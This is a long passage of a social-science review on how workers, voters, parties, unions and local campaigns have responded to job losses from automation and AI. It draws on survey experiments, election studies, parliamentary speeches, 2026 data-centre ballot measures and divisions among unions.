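Workers may respond more to seeing a program do their work than to reading about it. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished 2025 manuscript, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

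Gallego and other colleagues found a similar split in 2022. Information about the risks of new technology made people keener to slow it down, but no keener on compensation for those who lose out. Golin and Rauh's respondents, by contrast, wanted more redistribution after bad news. One possible explanation, which none of these studies tested directly, is that people who think they can still keep their jobs prefer to stop the technology, while those who see the loss as inevitable prefer compensation.

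For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

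Participants encouraged to use ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs than other participants. They thought better of AI and were less keen for the government to limit it. But they were more supportive of social policies that help people in economic difficulty, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think the participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about what it would do to other people.

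This could make a campaign against AI harder to organise as more people use it at work. An employee who finds a program helpful may vote for better unemployment benefits without wanting to stop the employer from buying it. But the participants already had accounts when most people had never tried the technology, so they were probably less wary than average. They also used the 2023 version of ChatGPT for less than half an hour. Someone who uses a more capable system every day and sees it take over one task after another may conclude otherwise.

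### Fear of job loss and trust in democracy

A gloomy message about AI could also discourage people from taking part in politics at all. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants considered a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others considered the reverse. Those who considered a future with fewer jobs were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI and reported a greater loss of trust in democracy. Granulo and colleagues had earlier found a similar loss of trust among 400 Americans.

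Granulo and colleagues compared people who thought about job losses with people who thought about new jobs. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that the effect was "very large" by statistical convention. That label is based on the gap between the two groups relative to the usual spread of answers, so it is a poor guide to how many people would skip a vote or a meeting. The effect may have arisen because thinking about job losses discouraged people or, equally, because thinking about new jobs encouraged them.

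This result seems to conflict with the petition experiment. People who read the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign a petition than those who read the optimistic one, whereas in Granulo and colleagues' experiments the gloomier group was less willing to take part. The difference may be due to how settled the future seemed. The fictional politician presented job losses as something the country could respond to, while participants who only imagine a future with fewer jobs may feel they have no say in it.

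In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that people's beliefs could change if they heard that AI's effect on jobs is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same forecast of job losses and telling only some of them about a union or a law that had changed an employer's plans.

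### From a survey to a real layoff

The experiments differ too much for a single average effect to mean anything, but their results can be set side by side.

| Study | What people saw or did | Effect on policy views | Effect on willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | Learned that the risk to their job was at least 50 points higher than they thought | Preferred income tax rate up 4 points | Likelihood of joining or staying in a union up 9.3 points, no clear change in plans to retrain |
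| Battiston and colleagues | Read a pessimistic speech about AI and jobs | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points | No clear change in willingness to sign a petition |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT for office tasks | More support for social policy, less for limits on AI | Not a main outcome |
| Granulo and colleagues | Considered a future with fewer jobs, compared with one with more | Less trust in democracy | Less willing to engage politically with AI |

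Policy views changed more readily than willingness to act. The only clear increase in willingness to act came after bad news about a person's own job, which raised interest in unions by 9.3 percentage points. If workers followed through on that interest as rarely as respondents did on the petition, the increase would shrink to about 0.6 points, or six extra members for every thousand workers.

A real layoff could have a much stronger effect than a paragraph in a survey, because people lose their income and can't forget it within two months. Haslberger and colleagues note that information often fails to change people's behaviour even where experience of a technology does. Most respondents had already heard warnings about AI and jobs, so one more may have added little.

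But surveys can also exaggerate how much a message moves people. Battiston and colleagues made participants prove that they had understood the speech, while a voter can ignore a politician and a worker can delete a union's email. Respondents answer within minutes of reading, with no opposing message in between. Researchers also tell them what caused the job losses, whereas an employer may cite weak demand. And as Marienthal's residents showed, people who have lost their jobs may have less energy for politics than people who are only imagining it.

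Respondents in these experiments also answer alone, without knowing whether a colleague has agreed to sign or strike. In Granovetter's model, a message that makes one more person willing to go first can lead a hundred others to follow, but a survey would record only the first person's change. A message could also make many people a little more willing to act and still produce no action if nobody is willing to start.

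Researchers could get closer to real conditions by randomising workplaces instead of individuals. Suppose an employer announces an AI system in 100 similar offices. A union could send an organiser to 50 of them, chosen at random, then count the signed union cards in all 100. This would measure what people did, and colleagues could persuade or discourage one another.

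## Votes, parties and parliaments

Workers can vote in secret, without a union, an organiser or a willing colleague. If they are angry about automation but have no outlet at work, their anger should show up in elections. Most research on this concerns industrial robots, which mainly replaced factory workers, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, which can also do office work.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

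*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Radical-right parties, such as the National Front in France, are nationalist and want much less immigration.

Anelli and colleagues used employment patterns from before robots spread to estimate how likely each voter would have been to work in each occupation, given characteristics such as education and region. They combined these probabilities with scores for how easily machines could do the work in each occupation, and with the pace of robot adoption in each country and year. Comparing voters by their current jobs would have been misleading, because a welder who lost a job to a robot may now be a security guard and would look as if robots had never been a threat.

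Suppose the old patterns give one man a 40% chance of factory work, which scores 0.8 for automation, and a 60% chance of driving, which scores 0.3. His vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. Another man, with a 10% chance of factory work and a 90% chance of driving, scores 0.35. The difference between their scores matters more in years when their country installs many robots.

Someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to support radical-right parties than someone at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. That is a large difference compared with the parties' average support of about 5%. But it could mean, for example, 7% support among more exposed people and 3.5% among less exposed ones, so the great majority of exposed voters still supported someone else.

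Exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. An earlier version of the research, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), found that they had less confidence in their ability to influence politics. This may help explain why discontent appears more readily in votes than in campaigns, which require more confidence and effort.

The exposure measure relies partly on education and other characteristics that affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots. The 2019 version therefore used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable, which helps to rule out causes peculiar to one country but not those common to all of them, such as Chinese competition in the industries that bought the most robots.

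The 2021 result held when Anelli and colleagues controlled for globalisation, hostility to immigrants and fear of losing social status. These controls could make the effect look too small. If insecure work makes people more hostile to immigrants, and that hostility leads them to support the radical right, controlling for hostility removes part of automation's effect.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

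Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked in *Political machinery* whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. They compared how the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. They had no count of the robots in each county, so they gave each area an exposure score based on its mix of industries and the national increase in robots per thousand workers in each industry. For example, if a fifth of an area's employees made cars and carmakers had added 10 robots per thousand workers, car making would add 2 to the area's score. The average score was 0.82.

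Trump gained more where exposure had risen more. In a simple comparison, each point of exposure was associated with an extra 2.0 percentage points for the Republicans. When Frey and colleagues controlled for population, jobs and trade, and compared counties only within the same state, the figure fell to 0.5. Their preferred estimate, which used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable, was 1.3.

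They then used this estimate to calculate what the results in close states would have been if exposure had risen less. The table shows Trump's lead in percentage points. A negative number means Hillary Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | Exposure rises 10% less | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
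| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Trump would have won even if exposure to robots had risen by only a quarter as much as it did. He loses only in the last column, where Pennsylvania switches by a margin of 0.01 points, about 600 votes out of six million. With the lower estimate of 0.5, only Michigan would have switched, and Trump would have won 290 electoral votes to 248. So robots may well have helped Trump in some places, but the study is weak evidence that they decided the election.

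Comparing 2016 with 2012 may also exaggerate the effect of robots. American robots are concentrated in the car industry, which the Obama administration rescued in 2009. Barack Obama campaigned on that rescue in 2012 against Mitt Romney, who had opposed it, so car-making areas may have been unusually favourable to the Democrats that year and returned to normal in 2016. Choosing areas by their industries in 1980 doesn't solve this, because many of the same places made cars then. Frey and colleagues also tried an instrument based on robot adoption in Europe, but in the strictest comparison it was too weak to be useful.

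County results also can't show who changed their vote. Anelli and colleagues studied individuals partly for this reason, since automation creates winners and losers within the same region.

### AI exposure and voting

There is much less evidence on AI. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* compares occupations in 26 European countries by how far their tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. People in occupations with more overlap were more likely to support the radical right. This is notable because AI can replace mental work, while robots mainly affected mid-skilled manual workers.

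But the survey data come from European Social Survey rounds that began in 2016, 2018 and 2020, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT. Few of the voters surveyed can have lost work to a language model, and many would not have known that their occupation was exposed. The link may reflect insecurity from earlier software, or something else these occupations share. A stronger test would follow the same voters from before 2022 until after their employers had adopted AI.

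### Blaming trade and immigration

Trump and European radical-right parties mostly offered tariffs and tighter borders, so a vote for them is not a vote to limit automation. Some voters may have wanted these policies for reasons unrelated to automation, but others may have blamed foreigners for job losses that automation caused.

In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, the political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) found that American public discussion in 2018 attributed lost factory jobs mainly to trade. In two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, she varied whether people saw trade or automation as the cause. The cause affected their support for international trade, how upset they were about the losses, and whether they thought tariffs could bring the jobs back. When trade was the cause, even a single lost job strengthened white Americans' sense of national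 superiority.

A mistake about the cause of job loss can change what people demand. Someone who thinks a machine took a job has little reason to expect a tariff to restore it, but someone who blames a Chinese factory may see a tariff as the obvious remedy. They may also see the loss as an injury to the whole country, which gives people in other occupations a reason to care.

Mutz's experiments don't show that threatened workers make this mistake, but the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, offers indirect evidence that they do. Respondents described their work, so researchers can match 2,652 of them to estimates of how easily computers could take over their occupations. Workers at higher risk were more opposed to free trade agreements and more in favour of restricting immigration, even after allowing for education, income, party and attitudes to other ethnic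 groups. Yet of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem, only three mentioned automation or technology.

The same pattern appeared among people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose work faces almost no competition from abroad. This is fairly good evidence that workers at risk of automation wrongly blame trade, rather than opposing it because imports also threaten their jobs. The evidence is weaker for immigration, because immigrants can compete for restaurant jobs. The survey also didn't ask people what they thought threatened their own jobs, so their views on policy are only indirect evidence of what they blame.

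Among people still in the labour force, those whose occupations had already been heavily automated were no more hostile to immigration than others, and were more favourable to trade. They may have kept their jobs because they worked well with the machines. Among people out of work, those whose past occupations had been more automated were more hostile to both immigration and trade.

Voters may also understand that machines are replacing workers and still prefer to limit trade rather than machines, as Chaudoin and Mangini argue. If so, better information would make little difference, which fits the results of Baobao Zhang's experiments.

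### Whether unions change the direction of the anger

Piero Stanig suspected that the reaction to automation had taken a right-wing form partly because unions had declined, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Unions could matter by telling members what is causing their problems and offering them something to do about it.

Unions clearly affect their members' views, according to *Unions don't just channel the political preferences of their workers* (2017), Kim and Margalit's summary of their survey of more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries. The full study, *Informed Preferences* (2017), examined views on trade. People who oppose trade might be more likely to join a union, so Kim and Margalit compared workers who could legally opt out of joining with workers who could not. They also examined what happened when a union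 reversed its position.

This influence doesn't necessarily reduce misattribution. Many American unions have campaigned against trade agreements, so their members may learn to blame imports for jobs that machines eliminated. A union bargaining over AI has a reason to tell members about the software, but one whose employer is also moving work abroad may find the foreign threat easier to explain.

Unions may still draw workers away from the radical right. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that unions lead workers to think about politics in terms of class more than ethnicity or culture. Workers in larger plants, where unions are usually stronger, are also less likely to support the radical right, though large plants differ from small ones in many other ways.

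Better evidence comes from American right-to-work laws, which weaken unions. In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points and turnout by two or three points. This suggests that unions raise turnout as well as influencing how people vote, but the study doesn't show how workers threatened by automation responded.

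Robots also seem to weaken unions. Few countries publish union density by region, so Agnolin and colleagues estimated it for 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. They used surveys to predict how likely different kinds of people were to be union members, and census data to count how many of each kind lived in each region. An increase of one standard deviation in a region's exposure to robots reduced its union density by about a third of a standard deviation.

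Regional union density fell mainly because jobs moved out of unionised industries. This can happen without anyone turning against unions. Suppose half of a region's 100 factory workers and a tenth of its 100 service workers are in a union, so its union density is 30%. If robots push 40 people from factories into services and density in each industry stays the same, regional density falls to 22% (30 factory members and 14 service members out of 200 workers).

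Automation can therefore create a grievance while shrinking the organisations that might have taken it up. This supports the view that weak organisation helps keep workers passive, although Agnolin and colleagues didn't test whether the loss of unions caused the move to the radical right.

### What members of parliament say about AI and work

Voters who do blame AI need someone to vote for. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined what parties offer them, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, India, Brazil, Japan and much of Europe.

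A search of the speeches for words related to AI and automation in many languages produced 19,411 candidates. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read these in the original language and identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity for them, or both, and what response the speaker proposed. The model received the text without the speaker's party affiliation.

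Chueri and Törnberg checked the model against human coders. The model agreed with the main coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. A second coder read 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed with the model on 85.8%. Coding errors are therefore unlikely to explain the broad results, though the results for the rarest categories are less certain.

Members of parliament still say little about AI and work, but they are discussing it much more often. Speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. So speeches about both AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

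Most of the proposed responses (55.2%) were investment and support for AI adoption. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation made up only 2.3%, even though Chueri and Törnberg defined it broadly enough to include unemployment benefits, shorter working hours and a basic income.

Only 27% of the proposed regulation concerned protecting workers from displacement, while more than a third concerned copyright, the media and creative work. Protections against displacement therefore made up about 6% of all proposed responses (0.218 × 0.272 = 0.059).

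Parties differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but a great deal in what they said about it.

| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% mentioned a threat, fewer than a third an opportunity | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Evenly split between restriction and adoption |
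| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally often | Investment and adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | 80–86% mentioned an opportunity, about a third a threat | Investment and adoption |

These percentages cover only speeches that expressed a clear view, and a speech could mention both threats and opportunities. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same political family, perhaps because ministers are responsible for economic growth.

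Research on robots has found that the radical right's supporters include many workers exposed to automation, yet its politicians mostly talk about AI as a way to make the nation competitive. Workers who turn to these parties because of automation are therefore unlikely to get limits on it.

Speeches are an imperfect guide to what parties would do. Chueri and Törnberg mostly studied debates in the main chamber, so they missed committee work, party manifestos and talks with unions. Members of parliament may also avoid discussing compensation because few voters have yet lost work to AI.

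### Do voters have nowhere to turn?

If voters mainly lack a political outlet, we would expect them to support limits on AI once a credible candidate proposes some. In much of Europe, voters who want limits already have a party that favours them, but it is usually small and on the radical left. Those who want less immigration as well as less automation may have to choose between the two, and judging by research on robots, they often choose less immigration. Americans have even less choice because two parties dominate their elections.

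But parties compete for votes, so they would have good reason to campaign on AI if many people were ready to change their vote over it. Gallup's polls and the experiment by Borwein and colleagues suggest that few are. Parties may be neglecting the issue because it is a low priority for voters, but voters are also unlikely to prioritise an issue that no party campaigns on.

Some candidates do report strong voter interest in AI. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Tom Perriello (2026) describes his campaign for Congress, which began in December 2025. He had planned to spend the first few months building trust on the price of groceries, health care and childcare before mentioning AI, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week. People who attend campaign events care more about politics than most, and Perriello was already an advocate on AI. Their questions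 suggest that some voters want to hear about AI, but not that they would change their vote over it.

The lack of a political outlet therefore seems to be a partial explanation. It explains well why anger about machines so often benefits politicians who say little about them, but is weaker at explaining why so few people vote for the parties that do want restrictions. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar districts where only some candidates make AI and jobs a central promise.

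### Bills in the United States Congress

In October 2025 the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's labour committee, published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, about six in ten, within ten years. The staff had used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each occupation's work machines could do, so the number is closer to a measure of exposure than to a forecast of layoffs. The report proposed a 32-hour working week with no cut in pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. As Chueri and Törnberg note, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres.

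A more modest proposal is to count the jobs AI is eliminating. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on workers laid off and posts left unfilled because of AI. The department would publish the totals.

Counting posts that employers leave unfilled would capture reduced hiring, which counts of announced layoffs miss. Publishing the figures could also make it harder for politicians to blame imports for every lost job. But employers would still decide which cuts to attribute to AI.

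Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants AI companies to pay for helping workers. His Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies and put money into an "AI Horizon Fund". Supporters quoted in his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the bill would pay for training, apprenticeships, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits.

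The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praised the bill, as did the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and a former president of Microsoft, Jon Shirley. Kelly's office chose which statements to publish, so the list doesn't show how much opposition the bill faces. Still, some large unions are willing to back a law that helps workers adapt to AI without stopping employers from using it, much as industrial unions accepted automation in the 1960s.

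The bill combines training with compensation, the response that politicians in the 33 parliaments mentioned least. Compensation may be easier for a broad coalition to support than a ban, because supporters don't have to agree on which uses of AI are harmful. But it would do little for a worker who values the job itself, and a tax on technology companies gives them a reason to lobby against it.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law before the midterm elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

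## Protests and campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The most visible opposition to AI in the United States, Mills Rodrigo notes, has come from people who don't want a data centre near their homes. AI companies want many more of these large buildings full of computers. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Opinion then turned against them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in July. In a poll for the climate news site Heatmap, opposition was 75% in August.

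Politicians responded by restricting data centres. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the country's first statewide moratorium. A few weeks later Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had long courted data centres, paused new grid connections. By December five states had suspended approvals and some 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026).

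### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centres. Citizens, rather than elected officials, had started more than half of the measures.

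Other counts differ slightly, probably largely because they use different definitions. Labor Notes reports that restrictions passed in 45 of 46 votes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes agreements with developers and purely advisory questions, which a stricter count might leave out.

Ohio had the most organised campaign. Conserve Ohio, a group with supporters from both parties, helped ten cities and villages propose charter changes to ban or limit very large data centres. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Some places were rejecting a specific project, while others had no project yet but had seen what happened to their neighbours. In June, Monterey Park in California had voted for a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to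 Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

The local measures are better evidence than the results for candidates, because the question on the ballot was only about data centres. Many candidates who promised limits on data centres won, including the next governors of Georgia and Maine, and political groups funded by the AI industry spent millions with little success. This is what we would expect if voters had lacked a political outlet and candidates then offered one. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, and Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

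### How much jobs have to do with it

Most accounts of opposition to data centres put household bills and the local environment first. Betz (2026) names electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Texas, rural voters were angry that the state gave data centres tax breaks while their schools closed.

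Some accounts of why people oppose data centres do mention jobs. Labor Notes lists fear of mass layoffs after bills, water and air pollution. Erlich (2026), in *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, mentions concern about the impact of AI alongside lost farmland and generous tax incentives. *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the socialist party newspaper Workers Vanguard, argues that many people fear for their jobs and see a data centre as one of the few things they can do anything about.

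None of these sources measures how many opponents were thinking about jobs, and researchers can't infer it from the polls. If 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and 75% oppose a local data centre, at least 54% must hold both views (79 + 75 − 100), even if the views are unrelated. A pollster could learn more by asking who would still object to a data centre that paid for its own power and used little water.

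Blocking a data centre protects a town's water but does little for its jobs, which is another reason to doubt that jobs are the main motive. An insurance company in Columbus can buy the same AI software whether or not a nearby village allows a data centre, because the computers that run it can be in another state. A voter who wanted only to save office jobs would gain little from a local ban, unless bans became common enough to slow the whole industry.

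### Why a building site is easier to organise around

People who object to a planned data centre know where it will be built and live near one another. They can find out who owns the land and when the council will vote, and if the council refuses permission, everyone can see that they have won. When a firm stops recruiting, it just doesn't advertise vacancies. A graduate who misses out on a job as a result has no nearby group of fellow objectors, no public hearing or vote to influence, and no clear way to win.

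Leaving is also harder for many residents than for many employees. A programmer who dislikes an employer's plans can look for another job without moving house, while a homeowner who dislikes a nearby data centre may have to sell at a lower price because of it. Hirschman's theory predicts that people who find it hard to leave will speak up.

Local campaigns also benefit from being small. Festus, Missouri, where a $6 billion data centre has been proposed, has about 12,000 residents. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* describes how volunteers there explained the issue to voters, drove neighbours to the polls and campaigned at polling places. A Republican who had criticised how officials communicated about the project won a county race in which no Democrat ran. A few dozen active people can influence an election of that size, and their neighbours will know whether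 they helped. Olson would have expected higher participation in such a campaign than in a national one.

Many campaigners already had the support of organisations. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led environmental groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In Indiana, a consumer group seeking a moratorium has had offers of help from both left and right, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue*. These cases fit well with McCarthy and Zald's argument that movements grow out of existing groups.

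The croppers of 1812 had a similar advantage, since they knew which machines they objected to and where to find them. But those machines did the croppers' own work, so breaking them directly protected their jobs.

### Why unions have no common campaign

Although seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their area, unions have not led the campaign against them or added their own demands about jobs. The unions disagree with one another about whether to stop construction.

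| Organisation | Whom it represents | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions | 14 construction unions | Supports data centres and has agreements with AI companies |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | About 900,000 electrical workers | Lobbies Congress against any ban |
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Backs a national moratorium |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Cabin crew | Wants a slowdown until there are rules on AI |
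| Office and Professional Employees | Office staff | Wants unions to unite against data centres |
| American Federation of Teachers | Nearly 2 million members, mainly in education | Wants safeguards, but no moratorium |
| AFL-CIO | 65 unions, including most of the above | Accepts data centres built by union labour |

Construction unions have a great deal to gain from data centres. Data centres made up only 2.3% of American construction spending in a June Census Bureau report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). But other private building was shrinking, and data centre work is concentrated in a few places. It accounts for close to half of the work done by members of IBEW Local 26, around Washington, D.C., according to WCMU (2026). One of the local's fourth-year apprentices earned $43 an hour and had just moved up to 60 hours a week.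 At time and a half for the extra 20 hours, that comes to $3,010 a week, compared with $1,720 for 40 hours.

Don Slaiman, who works for IBEW Local 26, argued for data centres in The New York Times in August 2026, calling them "the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers". He warned that if unions "reflexively say no", the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. In May, the IBEW had told members that data-centre bans "would eliminate critical opportunities for union workers" and given them a toolkit for lobbying Congress. The title of the union's own account of the boom, *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026), comes from a statement about how important the union is to the technology.

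Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees, replied to Slaiman in The Guardian in September, arguing that unions have to unite against data centres because of the technology the centres make possible. Office jobs are among the most exposed to AI, so Turner's members have more to lose than electricians do. The nurses' union is more worried about how employers use AI. Its co-president, Jamie Brown, said hospital executives were "moving at breakneck speed to implement untested, unregulated AI" and using it to justify unsafe staffing. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants, told Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place".

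The teachers' union takes a middle position. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared beside Senator Bernie Sanders when he called for a moratorium, but said afterwards that the union had not endorsed one and was calling for "protections and safeguards". The American Association of University Professors, which is affiliated with the teachers' union, did endorse it. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists the association and the nurses among the bill's supporters.

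The AFL-CIO has to keep all these unions together. At its convention in June, delegates passed a resolution calling for data centres to be built with union labour and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. They also asked for rules on AI at work. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, had said in April that choosing between workers and communities was a "false choice". Nelson thought the resolution fell short. It resembles the federation's response to automation in the 1950s and 1960s, when it accepted the machines and asked for help with the consequences. Parker's explanation was that leaders who represent many occupations seldom fight a technology that harms only some of them. It applies at least as well here, because this time some members build the data centres that others fear.

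Unions can act on other AI issues without agreeing about data centres. According to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026), the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human safety operator in every driverless taxi and lorry. The AFL-CIO is asking state legislatures to restrict AI surveillance of workers. So the split over data centres explains the lack of a joint campaign on them better than it explains why so few workers act within their own industries.

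### What construction unions get, and what they may lose

The building unions have turned their support into formal agreements. They announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, a month later, a labour agreement for a data centre campus in Michigan that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use. Labor Notes reports further deals with Meta and the investment company BlackRock to pay for apprenticeships and hire more union members. In September, electricians' and plumbers' unions joined OpenAI and the property investor Blackstone in a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026). Its launch statement promises "responsible" growth, while Bomey describes its purpose as fighting moratoriums.

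In return, the companies get allies whom local politicians find hard to dismiss. Union officers encourage members to attend council hearings in their work clothes. Fortune (2026) reports that unions also lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed. Opposition to data centres has probably helped the construction unions get these deals, because companies need union support more when local residents object.

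Union members' share of the work is uncertain. Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' union, told the Associated Press (2026) that members were working on more than 90% of American data centre projects. The contractors' association thinks only about a third of the labour is union. Both could be right, because a project with 50 union plumbers and 500 nonunion workers would count towards McManus's figure.

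Some organisers think the construction unions are making a mistake. In *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026), the veteran union organiser Stephen Lerner points out that about 80% of American construction workers belonged to a union at the end of the Second World War and only 11% do now. The industry added almost 7 million jobs, but union membership stayed at around a million. He thinks unions concentrated on the best-paid large projects and let the rest of the industry become nonunion, and that data centres could make this worse. He argues that "unions grow when they are part of something larger than themselves", so he wants them to join the opposition to data centres.

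Lerner's history explains persuasively why the boom may not rebuild the unions, but it is weaker as advice to an electrician in Virginia, who would give up a well-paid job now for a larger movement that may never form. This is Olson's problem again, made harder because the electrician would lose far more than $200 by taking part.

Some construction workers are less enthusiastic about data centres than their union leaders are. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine union locals that build them. Many complained about conditions on site, and some worried about higher electricity bills or their union becoming unpopular with its neighbours. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, where data centres make up 60% of the local's work, said there were almost no experienced electricians on site to train apprentices. The sample is small, and Labor Notes often criticises union officials, so it may attract members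 who are also critical of them.

### Marches and walkouts

Protests against AI itself have been much smaller. On 17 September 2026, about two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

A month later the campaign group Irreplaceable called a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions had founded the group in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that people rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses on 20 October, and that about two dozen came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If that turnout was typical, about 1,200 people took part nationally. The number could be several times higher, since a campus rally may draw more people than one outside an office on the edge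 of a city.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, only one of which, National Nurses United, is a union. It also lists 22 walkout sites, 19 of them universities. Students have good reason to worry about entry-level jobs, and they can leave a lecture without losing a day's pay. But employers lose no money when students walk out. Jobs were only one of the group's concerns, along with children's safety, electricity bills and the risk that AI could threaten human existence.

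Many Americans were willing to protest that autumn. Three days before the walkout, an estimated 9 million people took part in about 3,000 "No Kings" events against President Trump, according to San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026). This was the movement's fourth such day, and turnout had grown each time, so comparing it with a group less than three months old is a little unfair. Still, lack of time or fear of crowds cannot explain such a large difference.

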